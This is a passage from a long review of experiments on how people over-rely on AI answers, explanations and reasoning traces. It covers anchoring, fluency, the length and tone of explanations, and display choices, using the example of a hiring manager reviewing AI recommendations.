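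Some AI explanations have been described as "plausible but wrong". An AI can also give a right answer for a wrong reason, and a reader who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself, so the AI saves her no time.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and noted whether people and the AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. In the remaining three, people and the AI together did better than either alone both with explanations and with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this pattern is not an independent test. The maze studies are a more direct test because the researchers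 chose the explanations in advance.

Readers can often verify only part of an answer. If a route crosses a wall, that proves the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no solution. Fok and Weld also expect that if the task were to pick the exit with the shortest route, showing the route to one exit would not help, but showing the shortest route to every exit would. The manager's ranking has the same problem, because a paragraph about applicant 20 can't show that applicant 20 is better than applicant 21. No explanation can prove how someone will perform in a job they have not started.

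If this argument is right, a useful explanation will raise d′, the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while an explanation she cannot check will mostly change c, her readiness to accept an answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a related measure, "error verifiability", which is whether a justification helps people make that distinction.

Making AI answers easier to check does not always make people rely on them less. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: a PDF alone, retrieved passages, and an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made people more efficient than the PDF alone, without lowering their accuracy. But people relied on the AI less with the passages and more with the explanations. The effort of checking cannot explain this difference by itself. Participants did not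 rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other aids, yet they trusted the AI more when they had seen an explanation.

### Anchoring on what appears first

Anchoring means starting from the first piece of information you receive and adjusting too little afterwards. If the manager sees "reject" before she opens the CV, she may look for reasons to reject and settle on the gap in 2023. She might have given more weight to the two years of planning experience if she had read the CV first.

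*Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) argues that the risk of over-reliance is greatest early on, when people are still working out what a large body of material means. One example is a crime investigator who sees an AI's account of how the clues fit together before forming her own theory. People may also anchor on their first experience of a system, since good early results can leave a lasting favourable impression.

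The evidence for anchoring is less direct than the evidence about the effort of checking. Cheng and Houben's position paper has no experiment and extends research on how people influence one another when they share ideas too early. Fok and Weld also warn that explanations can anchor people who have not yet formed a view, but they rely on earlier studies.

To test for anchoring directly, researchers could show all participants the same AI answer and explanation, either before or after they look at the evidence themselves. Checking takes the same effort in both cases, so anchoring would predict a difference between them, but the theory that people rely on AI to avoid the effort of checking would not. Participants should not record their own answer before seeing the AI's, because reluctance to abandon it could produce the same difference.

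### Fluent text and the feeling of understanding

Fluent writing, meaning writing that is easy to take in, can make readers feel they have followed the reasoning, and they may mistake that feeling for having checked it. This is an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its faithfulness and its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goals). A fluent explanation may be plausible without being faithful or useful.

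Studies of empty explanations come closest to isolating how much an explanation raises trust just by being present. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. They compare it to a 1978 study in which people were more willing to let someone use a photocopier when the request included a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make copies". Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones.

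These results concern trust and compliance, so they don't show that fluent writing makes people accept more wrong answers. To test that, researchers would have to change how smoothly a text reads without changing its content. If fluency is the cause, readers should report that they understand an explanation but miss an error planted in it.

### Length and detail as signs of quality

When a colleague writes ten pages on a decision, the length suggests that she put work into it. Readers who judge a language model's output the same way may find a long reasoning trace reassuring without reading it.

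In the maze studies, people who received written directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw only the answer. This is some evidence that additional text does not make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. But the researchers had deliberately removed features that might affect trust, and a list of left and right turns does not look much like expert reasoning.

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more answers with a full trace than with a summary. The increase was mainly in right answers, so trust in length alone probably does not explain it, since that should raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Traces and summaries also differ in content, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. A better test would add sentences that contain no new information and measure whether acceptance rises.

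### Crediting oneself with the AI's competence

After reading a good answer, people may feel that they could have produced it themselves. They then see less reason to check it, because it feels like their own conclusion.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment with rewards, people's confidence averaged 82.2% on questions where they could use the chatbot and 77.5% on a question where they could not. Their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but when it was wrong, they answered only 37.7% of questions correctly, compared with about 53% without a chatbot.

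This is indirect evidence, because people may have been confident in the chatbot rather than in themselves. To separate the two, researchers could ask people to predict how well they would do on similar questions without the AI, and then test them. If people are crediting themselves with the AI's competence, they should overestimate their scores, and by more than people who never used it.

### What a longer trace should do

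These causes lead to different predictions about what happens when a product shows a longer trace.

| Cause | Effect of a longer trace on false acceptance | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost | Higher than with a short trace that is easier to check, but no higher than with the answer only | Link to the line that settles the question |
| Lack of verifiability | Lower if the added text contains something the reader can check, otherwise unchanged | Add evidence that could prove the answer wrong |
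| Anchoring | Little effect, because order matters more | Show the evidence before the verdict |
| Fluency | Higher if the added text reads smoothly, possibly lower if it is full of false starts | Keep the content but make the prose less polished |
| Length as a sign of quality | Higher, even if the reader skips the text | Remove padding |
| Credited competence | Uncertain, but readers overrate their own ability | Have readers try similar cases without the AI |

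The comparison with the answer-only condition is especially useful for testing whether effort alone explains overreliance. If it did, a reader could ignore a long trace and do no worse than with the answer alone. If she accepts more wrong answers when she sees the trace, it must be influencing her in some other way.

Acceptance rates alone cannot show why people rely on AI output. Shaw and Nave found that, across three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. They classify these cases as "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopted the answer with little scrutiny. But some of them may have examined the answer and missed the error. Records of what people opened and how long they spent on it would help distinguish the two. A manager who accepts a recommendation without opening the trace may need a quicker way to check it, while better evidence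 may be what's needed if the manager reads the whole trace and still accepts a wrong answer.

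## Whether to show the AI's reasoning, and in what form

When an AI system shows its reasoning, a reader may catch a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone. Suppose the system recommends rejecting the warehouse supervisor and the manager opens the reasoning. She may find a bad step, such as treating a requirement of "two years or more" as "more than two". She may notice that the reasoning leaves out something she learned on the phone, such as the six months he ran the planning desk while a colleague was ill. Or the reasoning may show uncertainty about the gap in 2023, which suggests that this file deserves more time than the others.

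Seeing the AI's reasoning can help a reader catch an error only if she can check the faulty step or knows the missing fact, and only if the display preserves any hesitation in the reasoning. A well-written case for rejection may also simply persuade her. Several recent experiments have tested whether people who see the reasoning catch more errors or just agree with the AI more often.

### When the reader knows something the AI does not

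*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people use a fact that the AI lacks. In an online experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The personality score represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The correct decision came from a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit (1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). Participants learned the pattern from ten past hiring decisions, which the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also received.

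The experiment had two phases of 20 candidates each. In the first, participants and the AI had only the scores for education and experience. In the second, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For every candidate, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but did not learn along the way which ones were correct. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second. A good judge would therefore follow it less in the second phase.

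One group saw only the recommendation, after a pause in which a spinner indicated that the AI was thinking. A second group also read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
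| Fall in agreement, in percentage points | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Rise in accuracy from first to second phase, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Every group followed the AI less and became more accurate once they knew more than it did, but people who saw reasoning adjusted less. In the second phase, they agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than people who saw no reasoning, and their accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points less. These differences were statistically significant. Three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect on agreement as one.

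The title's claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge is a little strong, since people who saw extensive reasoning still made 82% of the no-reasoning group's gain. But the reasoning did make them agree with the AI more, even though they had made their own decision first and knew that the AI lacked the most important score.

The first of the study's two weaknesses is that participants read a rewritten version of the model's reasoning rather than the original. Chen and colleagues had a language model turn Gemini's trace into three alternative reasons that support the final decision. They told it to write a first-person narrative that sounded as if the writer was still working things out and, for the brief version, to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

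One example in the paper shows how much the AI's reasoning can leave out. The candidate scores 1 for education and 3 for experience. In the brief version, the AI recommends rejection because the company once turned down someone with the same experience score and a 4 for education. But the ten past decisions also include someone with a 4 for education and only a 2 for experience who got the job. Two other candidates had the same scores as each other, but only one got the job. The record looks inconsistent, probably because it leaves out personality fit, and an explanation that acknowledged the inconsistency would have sounded less certain. The extensive version mentions the successful candidate with less experience but dismisses the comparison, and neither version mentions the pair with identical scores.

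Participants therefore read something closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to a reasoning trace. The study is good evidence about one-sided justifications, but it applies to the summaries in real products only to the extent that those also leave out doubts. It cannot show whether including doubts would have helped.

The other weakness concerns the accuracy gain, which is second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy. A smaller gain can mean that people used personality fit less well in the second phase, or that they were more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was a good idea. If one group rises from 60% to 78% and another from 63% to 78%, the second group has the smaller gain but ends up just as accurate. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, so higher first-phase accuracy explains part of the result.

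The agreement figures limit how much of the difference in gains can come from higher accuracy in the first phase. With only two possible decisions, each extra agreement with the AI can add at most one correct decision. In the first phase, the extensive group agreed with the AI 2.0 points more often than the no-reasoning group, so its accuracy was at most 2.0 points higher. The gains differ by 3.2 points, so at least 1.2 points must come from lower accuracy in the second phase. For brief reasoning, the gains differ by 2.0 points, of which at least 0.7 must come from lower accuracy in the second phase.

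Assuming that reasoning did not make people less likely to accept either right or wrong recommendations, extensive reasoning lowered second-phase accuracy by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. This range ignores sampling error. Anyone running a similar experiment should compare the groups' accuracy separately in each phase, because they can't tell from a difference in gains which phase the harm occurred in.

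The setting also limits how well the study's findings apply to real hiring. Unlike in real hiring, a formula determined the right answer, and impressions from interviews were given as scores from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues note that experts might rely more confidently on their own knowledge, or might find reasoning in their field's jargon even more convincing.

### Full traces and summaries on logic problems

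In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 559 participants worked through ten logic problems and then estimated how many they had solved. They had no information that the AI lacked, but each problem contained everything they needed to check it.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
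| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |

Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Their estimates also barely predicted their scores, with a correlation of about 0.1 or less in each group.

The low score with full traces is hard to interpret as evidence against showing them, because that group used a different model and had an answer button. The researchers gave the trace group gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, does not reveal full traces. To make the comparison fairer, they chose ten problems on which each model, working alone, got five right.

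This matches the models' scores but not the conversations that followed. Participants could ask follow-up questions, and one model may have been better at explaining a problem or identifying its own mistakes when challenged. All three groups scored higher than the models alone, so participants were improving on the AI's first answers, and GPT-5 may have helped them do so more than gpt-oss-20b did.

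The researchers added the button, which appeared only after the trace had finished, so that people would form their own view before seeing the answer. They argue that this should have raised the group's score, so the harm from traces may be larger than measured. But the button may have lowered the score, for example if some people read the trace, thought they could predict the answer and never looked at it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button.

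Palod and colleagues gave every group in their exam experiment the same AI answers. They found no such loss among people who read full traces, but the groups were very small.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. The two groups' scores were almost the same, but people who saw summaries trusted the AI more and rated the chatbot more interesting to use (an average of 1.31, compared with 0.73, on a scale from −3 to +3). They also spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, although some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

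Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical analysis to examine whether trust or enjoyment could explain this result. People who saw reasoning enjoyed the chatbot more, and people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. This fits the idea that people mistake a smooth experience for good performance. But the researchers did not vary enjoyment themselves, so people may instead have enjoyed the task more because they believed they were doing well.

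Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. The researchers sorted these descriptions into groups.

| How people said they used the AI | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| As the main source of answers | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| As a guide to working through the problem | 31.1% | 39.2% |
| To compare with an answer of their own | 20.8% | 28.6% |
| Found the reasoning a burden | 10.4% | not a separate group |

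Only a minority in each group used the AI's reasoning to check the answer, by comparing it with their own. Some trace readers asked the model for a shorter version, including one who asked it to "dumb it down", in effect turning their trace into a summary. Participants may have described their own behaviour too favourably. In a separate questionnaire, those who reported the most planning and checking of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

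The researchers also see their results as evidence against the theory that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes. They read the theory as predicting that a long, effortful explanation will reduce over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted the opposite. The effort of checking still cannot by itself explain why people with traces did worse than people with only the answer, though the change of model might.

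### Finding a planted error

Showing reasoning helps readers catch errors only if they can find the faulty step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people recruited through university classes to find errors planted in worked solutions. GPT-5 had answered 140 arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the 27 problems it got right in all six, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the comparison. They then altered some of the solutions so that each contained one wrong calculation or one false premise.

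Each participant looked at one problem in all six formats, some with an error, and said which step was wrong, if any. In the table, a false alarm means reporting an error in a sound solution.

| Format | What the reader sees | Overall favourite | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | A series of steps leading to the answer | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Subproblems ("Least-to-Most") | Smaller questions, answered in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
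| Majority answer ("Self-Consistency") | Steps from one of several attempts, with a score for how many agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | An answer without developed reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan first ("Plan-and-Solve") | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Template ("Buffer of Thoughts") | A general method, then its use on the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

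The most popular format put the plan first, but people found the faulty step far more often with plain steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that best help them check an answer. The figures only partly support this. Plain steps were nearly as popular as the plan-first format, with 11 of the 50 participants (22%) choosing them and 13 (26%) choosing the plan. People also rated plain steps the easiest to understand and said they would rely on them most.

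The difference in finding errors is harder to dismiss. Each person judged each format only once in this task, and the published percentages are consistent with people finding 21 of 22 errors with plain steps and 12 of 21 with plans, a gap that chance is unlikely to produce. The false alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 and 5 of 26, a difference of only three answers that could easily be due to chance.

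Breaking a problem into subproblems had a more mixed effect. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, more people chose subproblems than any other format, and they found most of the errors in it. But they also reported errors in about a fifth of the sound solutions. Someone reviewing job applications in this format might catch most of the AI's mistakes but also waste time on many sound recommendations.

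Two features of the design affect these numbers. People saw the same problem six times, so they could find an error by noticing that one version differed from the others. A manager who sees one piece of reasoning about one applicant can't do that, and would probably find fewer errors. Also, the researchers planted errors in the factual problems only for the subproblem and template formats, so those two formats' scores cover a wider range of problems than the other formats' scores. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between plain steps and plans.

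The experiment also tested whether structure helps people see which parts of the reasoning matter. Participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. Headings and plans may make reasoning look organised without helping readers see where to check.

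The solutions in this study were short, with fewer than four steps on average. Raw traces are usually far longer and less orderly, so the success of plain steps supports giving readers a brief worked solution, but it doesn't show that people can find errors in a full trace.

### Turning reasoning into a diagram

A diagram can show how claims depend on one another, which readers of a paragraph have to work out for themselves. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a model's argument into a graph. Boxes contain shortened claims, and lines show which claims support or oppose others. Readers can open and close branches, or hover over a box to see its full text.

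The researchers tested the system on 204 people. Some received verbal problems, such as ordering seven objects from a list of clues, and others received visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern of shapes. Within each type, about half the participants saw the argument as a graph and the rest saw it as organised text. Both versions contained the same claims, so the comparison tests the form of the reasoning, not its content.

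Participants answered 15 questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, read an argument and could then change their answer. The argument supported a wrong answer on five of the questions. The table shows how results with a graph differed from results with text, in percentage points. The two figures marked "about" are calculated here from the paper's statistical model.

| Outcome | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
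|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |

On verbal problems, people who saw a graph accepted fewer wrong answers and corrected more of them than people who saw text, but rejected right answers about as often. This suggests that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical. The benefit came from the hard problems, where acceptance of wrong answers fell by 19.9 points and corrections rose by 18.2. The graph made no clear difference on easy problems.

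On visual puzzles, people with a graph did worse at both difficulty levels. They rejected many more right answers and corrected far fewer wrong ones. They also accepted more wrong answers, but that increase was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that fits better is that a graph made of words draws readers' attention away from the puzzle's shapes, which they have to look at to check a claim about the pattern. Several participants asked for highlights on the puzzle itself. The other explanation is that the graph made people feel they understood the puzzle, so they checked less. They did spend less time on each question (28.2 seconds, compared with 36.7 with text), but if the graph had mainly made the AI's argument look more credible, they should have accepted more of its right answers, and they accepted fewer.

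Although the graph helped on verbal problems, people who used it there were less satisfied and found it harder to use than people who were given text. On visual puzzles, where the graph did harm, its users found it more satisfying, engaging and helpful than others found text. A company that picked whichever form users said they liked would have picked the wrong one for both kinds of problem.

The benefit on verbal problems may depend on the reader, since it appeared mainly among people who said they enjoy thinking hard. Across both kinds of problem, these people also rejected more right answers when they had a graph. The wrong arguments were somewhat artificial. The researchers picked a wrong answer at random and had a model argue for it, and half of the resulting graphs they inspected contained a conclusion that did not follow from the evidence. Errors a model makes when solving a problem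 itself may be harder to spot.

Full reasoning traces are too long to read comfortably, so *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Each phase has a one-sentence summary, and readers can click through to the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other places them along a timeline.

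Eighteen people used the raw trace and both interactive versions, the timeline and the blocks, with a different problem each time. They found the timeline easier than the raw trace and the blocks less work than the raw trace, and 17 of them preferred one of the interactive versions. They also wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's approach when they used the interactive versions. Their typical error in estimating how much of the trace consisted of checking fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but this was an unfair test because the interactive versions displayed the figure.

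The study provides little evidence on whether such displays help people catch mistakes, because the problems were too easy for any display to make a difference. In one, participants had to check how many hair clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged correctly whether the AI's answer was right when they used the raw trace, 17 when they used the blocks, and 16 when they used the timeline. Results were also mixed for finding their way around the trace. With the raw text, 11 participants located the point where the model became confident in its answer, compared with 13 using the blocks and 8 using the timeline.

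The displays showed that in two of the three traces, 65% and 88% of the steps went over or refined earlier work. One participant noticed that the model had already solved each problem before this checking began. A designer could therefore remove most of a trace and keep the solution, but would risk removing expressions of doubt too.

It is unclear how readers would respond to those doubts. Some participants said the repeated checks made them less sure of the AI, while most of the others felt more confident because they understood its reasoning better. Showing doubts helps readers only if the model's reasoning contains more of them when it is wrong, and none of these experiments tested that.

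### Choosing between no reasoning, a summary and a full trace

The right choice depends mainly on what information readers have that the AI lacks, and on whether they can check its output. Designers can reasonably start with the following defaults, though no experiment has compared them all.

| The reader's situation | What to show first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has important information that the AI lacks | The answer and a note of what the AI did not have | Chen and colleagues: people gained most from private knowledge when they saw no reasoning |
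| Has the same information and can check the steps | A short series of steps that includes the facts and calculations the answer depends on | Lim and colleagues: people found nearly all planted errors in plain steps |
| Has to follow a complicated verbal argument | Steps, with a graph available | Wang and colleagues: graphs helped on hard verbal problems |
| Cannot check the steps | The answer only | Fernandes and colleagues: summaries raised trust but not scores, even where checking was possible |
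| Has to investigate how the model reached an answer | The full trace, in sections that open to the original text | Felder and colleagues: people found a structured trace easier to understand |

The first row applies to a manager who has interviewed the applicant. Reasoning that a model writes from the CV can only repeat the case in the CV, and the interview may have given her good reason to discount it. She needs the note so that she knows which facts the AI had. But every group in the hiring experiment received this information, so the results don't show how much it helped.

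Showing her the reasoning could still help if the model has misread the CV. Her private knowledge from the interview won't reveal the mistake, but a list of the facts the model used might. A designer can list those facts without arguing for a conclusion: "Planning experience: two years. Requirement: three years. Interview notes: not available." This avoids the one-sided prose that participants read in the experiment, but nobody in these studies tested such a list, so its advantage is only a prediction.

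A manager who has only the applicant's CV can check a short series of the AI's reasoning steps against it, and those steps should be specific enough that she could find them wrong. For example, she can check "the applicant has two years of planning experience and the post requires three", but not "the applicant's background is not an ideal match". Whoever designs the summary should also compare a sample of summaries with the original reasoning traces to see whether the summariser omits doubts or opposing evidence.

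The argument for showing only the answer is weakest when the AI is nearly always right, because reasoning that persuades readers to agree with the AI will then usually improve their decisions. But such reasoning does harm when the AI is wrong, and companies employ human reviewers to catch those errors.

Full traces suit people who investigate why a model behaved as it did, such as a developer looking into a run of strange rejections. These readers have time to read a full trace and may need the false starts that a summary leaves out, though the trace may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its decision. Someone deciding on 200 applications in an afternoon doesn't have time to check full traces, and would learn little from them that a good series of steps wouldn't show.

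Many products hide the reasoning behind a button or a drop-down menu, leaving readers to choose whether to see it. Fernandes and colleagues left this arrangement out of their experiment, and Chen and colleagues made people wait while the reasoning appeared word by word. Results from people who were shown the reasoning without asking for it may not hold for people who choose to open it. Those who open it may already doubt the answer, in which case the reasoning could help them find a mistake or lead them to drop a sound objection. A company can begin to find out which happens by recording each reader's decision before and after opening the reasoning, in cases where it later learns the right answer.

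## Wording the reasoning: length, certainty and tone

A company that shows some of the AI's reasoning also has to choose how to word it. A manager may respond differently to "The post requires three years of planning experience and the CV lists two" than to "I'm fairly sure he lacks the experience", even though both support the same recommendation. Researchers isolate the effect of wording by keeping the AI's answer the same and changing only the length, certainty or tone of the text beside it.

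### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation that the model wrote after answering. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

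The researchers also measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which readers never saw. The area under the curve, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 means guessing), was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models but only 0.59 to 0.60 for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

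Another 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty. The shortest explanations had a median of 9 words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in each version.

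People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers without reasons, and most confident in those with a long explanation. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without reasons, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. The researchers assigned the certainty wording regardless of whether the model was right, so "I am sure" often misled people. This probably lowered both figures, but it affected all lengths equally.

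Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a shortcut for judging quality. This is plausible, but the longer explanations also contained more arguments, and readers who knew little about the subject may have found those arguments convincing.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The certainty wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure", higher with "somewhat sure" and highest with "sure".

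The researchers then simulated a product that uses "not sure" when the model's internal confidence is low, "somewhat sure" when it is moderate and "sure" when it is high. They kept only the ratings where the wording a participant saw happened to match the model's confidence. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better. This held for all three models.

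Nobody in the study used a product that consistently matched its wording to its certainty. People who used one might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop believing it after one confident mistake.

Matching the wording did not help participants answer the exam questions. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of those questions and the model was right on 39%. Someone warned that answer A is doubtful still doesn't know whether B, C or D is right. The manager could make better use of the warning, because she can open the file and check.

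A company would first need a reliable measure of the model's confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that commercial APIs typically withhold the internal probabilities. Asking the model how confident it is may not work either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% whether their explanations were good or bad. Newer models may do better, but a company should compare their stated confidence with how often they are right before showing it to anyone.

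### Correct reasoning and confident phrasing

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correct reasoning separately from the effect of expressed certainty. They showed 68 people six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Three answers came with correct reasoning, and three came with flawed reasoning, such as a statement that Miami is in California, but still reached the right conclusion. In each group of three, the reasoning ended once with a sentence expressing certainty, once with a sentence expressing hesitation, and once with neither.

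| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Certain ending | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No such ending | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Hesitant ending | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |

Correct reasoning raised acceptance by 8 percentage points compared with flawed reasoning. A confident ending raised it by 12 points compared with a hesitant one, so the wording of one sentence mattered at least as much as whether the reasoning was sound. The published averages don't show whether a confident ending made people overlook flaws, because they combine results for correct and flawed reasoning.

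The AI's answers all seem to have been right, so the hesitant ending and the flawed reasoning each made people reject more right answers. The study cannot show whether hesitation would also have made people reject more wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it immediately, another after a short delay, and a third only after pressing a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88% respectively, and the researchers found no significant effect of timing. But each group had only about 23 people. Compared with showing the reasoning immediately, the button changed acceptance by between −11 and +9 percentage points, according to a rough 95% interval calculated here from the published averages and spreads. The study could have missed an effect as large as that of flawed reasoning, so its result doesn't show that timing makes no difference.

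### When expressed doubt reduces over-reliance

Hesitant wording helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose the manager accepts 90% of confidently worded recommendations and 60% of hesitantly worded ones, whether they are right or wrong. As before, the AI is right about 160 applicants and wrong about 40.

| Where the hesitant wording appears | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Correct decisions out of 200 |
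|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 90% | 90% | 148 |
| On every recommendation | 60% | 60% | 112 |
| On 50 chosen at random | 82.5% | 82.5% | 139 |
| On 30 wrong and 20 right ones | 86% | 67.5% | 151 |

Hedging everything prevents the most false acceptances, but it makes the manager reject far more right recommendations than wrong ones. Hedging at random does the same on a smaller scale. Only the last arrangement helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones, raising d′ from 0 to about 0.64. It also gives her the most correct decisions, although the gain is small because this AI is usually right.

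The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues supports the last row. The experiment by Sun and colleagues illustrates the downside of expressing doubt about correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* also cites experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve accuracy.

Before adding hedges, a company can test them on past cases with known answers. If the model hedges on 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the hedges will only make readers more reluctant to accept any of its answers.

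### Confident tone and missed errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tone affects how closely people examine reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation, a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also changed individual words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("clear", "without doubt").

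| Tone | Reported an error in the reasoning | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, but they did not agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. Most of the difference was between neutral and confident wording, so deleting "clearly" and "without doubt" may help more than adding "perhaps".

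The percentages in the table probably overstate how much tone affected whether people noticed real errors. People reported errors in 39.4% of the reasoning with a missing step, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the reasoning that had none. The overall rates in the table are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they appear to include these false alarms. A confident tone may have made people less likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. But Park and colleagues report that it had its largest effect on missing steps, which suggests that people overlooked some real errors too.

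Missing steps matter most in practice because they were also the most common problem the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models. A reader can see a contradiction on the page but has to work out that a step is absent.

Whether people reported an error also depended on the verdict. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of people reported an error if the verdict matched the scenario's label in the source dataset, compared with 27% if it didn't. Some people may have called the reasoning wrong because they disliked the conclusion. In the hiring example, the manager may examine the reasoning closely if the AI rejects an applicant she likes, and skim it if she already doubted him.

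Tone did not affect agreement here, but the closing sentence in the experiment by Sun and colleagues did affect acceptance. People may respond more to a direct statement such as "I'm somewhat hesitant" than to scattered words such as "might". They may also have firmer opinions about moral questions than about facts they cannot check. Park and colleagues also asked people about errors before asking whether they agreed, a step most products leave out, so even those who read a confident explanation had to consider whether it was wrong.

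### Training explanations on the decisions people make

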